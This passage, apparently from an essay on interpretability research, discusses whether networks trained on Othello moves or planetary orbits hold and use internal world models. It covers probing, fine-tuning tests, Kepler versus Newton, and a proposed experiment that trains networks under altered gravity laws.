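The Othello result is compatible with earlier work, cited by Shai and colleagues, that found the positions of the pieces in the activations of Othello networks. A network may contain information about the board without using it to learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues point out that ordinary probes cannot show which of several readable descriptions a network uses. Their own method tests the network together with the fine-tuning procedure, so a failure might mean that fine-tuning failed to use information that was there. The tests still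 have practical value, because networks that did better on them also did better when fine-tuned for other tasks that depend on the same underlying state.

It is also unclear how much Newtonian mechanics the network should have learned from the orbits. As Vafa and colleagues note, Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from geometric patterns, decades before Newton explained them with a law of force. Training a network only to predict positions does little to push it beyond such patterns. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so the orbits contain little information about the size of the force. They do contain information about its direction and how it weakens with distance, so the missing masses cannot fully explain a nonsensical law.

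The experiment changes the task but not the world, so it differs from the counterfactual test. If gravity weakened slightly faster with distance, each ellipse would slowly rotate, and a network trained on those orbits would presumably learn to predict the rotation. Its predictions would depend correctly on the law of gravity even if it had no representation of force it could apply to a new problem. Training networks under several laws of gravity, with many seeds for each, would show whether anything inside them also changes with the law according to a stable rule, as the attention pattern does with x in Mess3.
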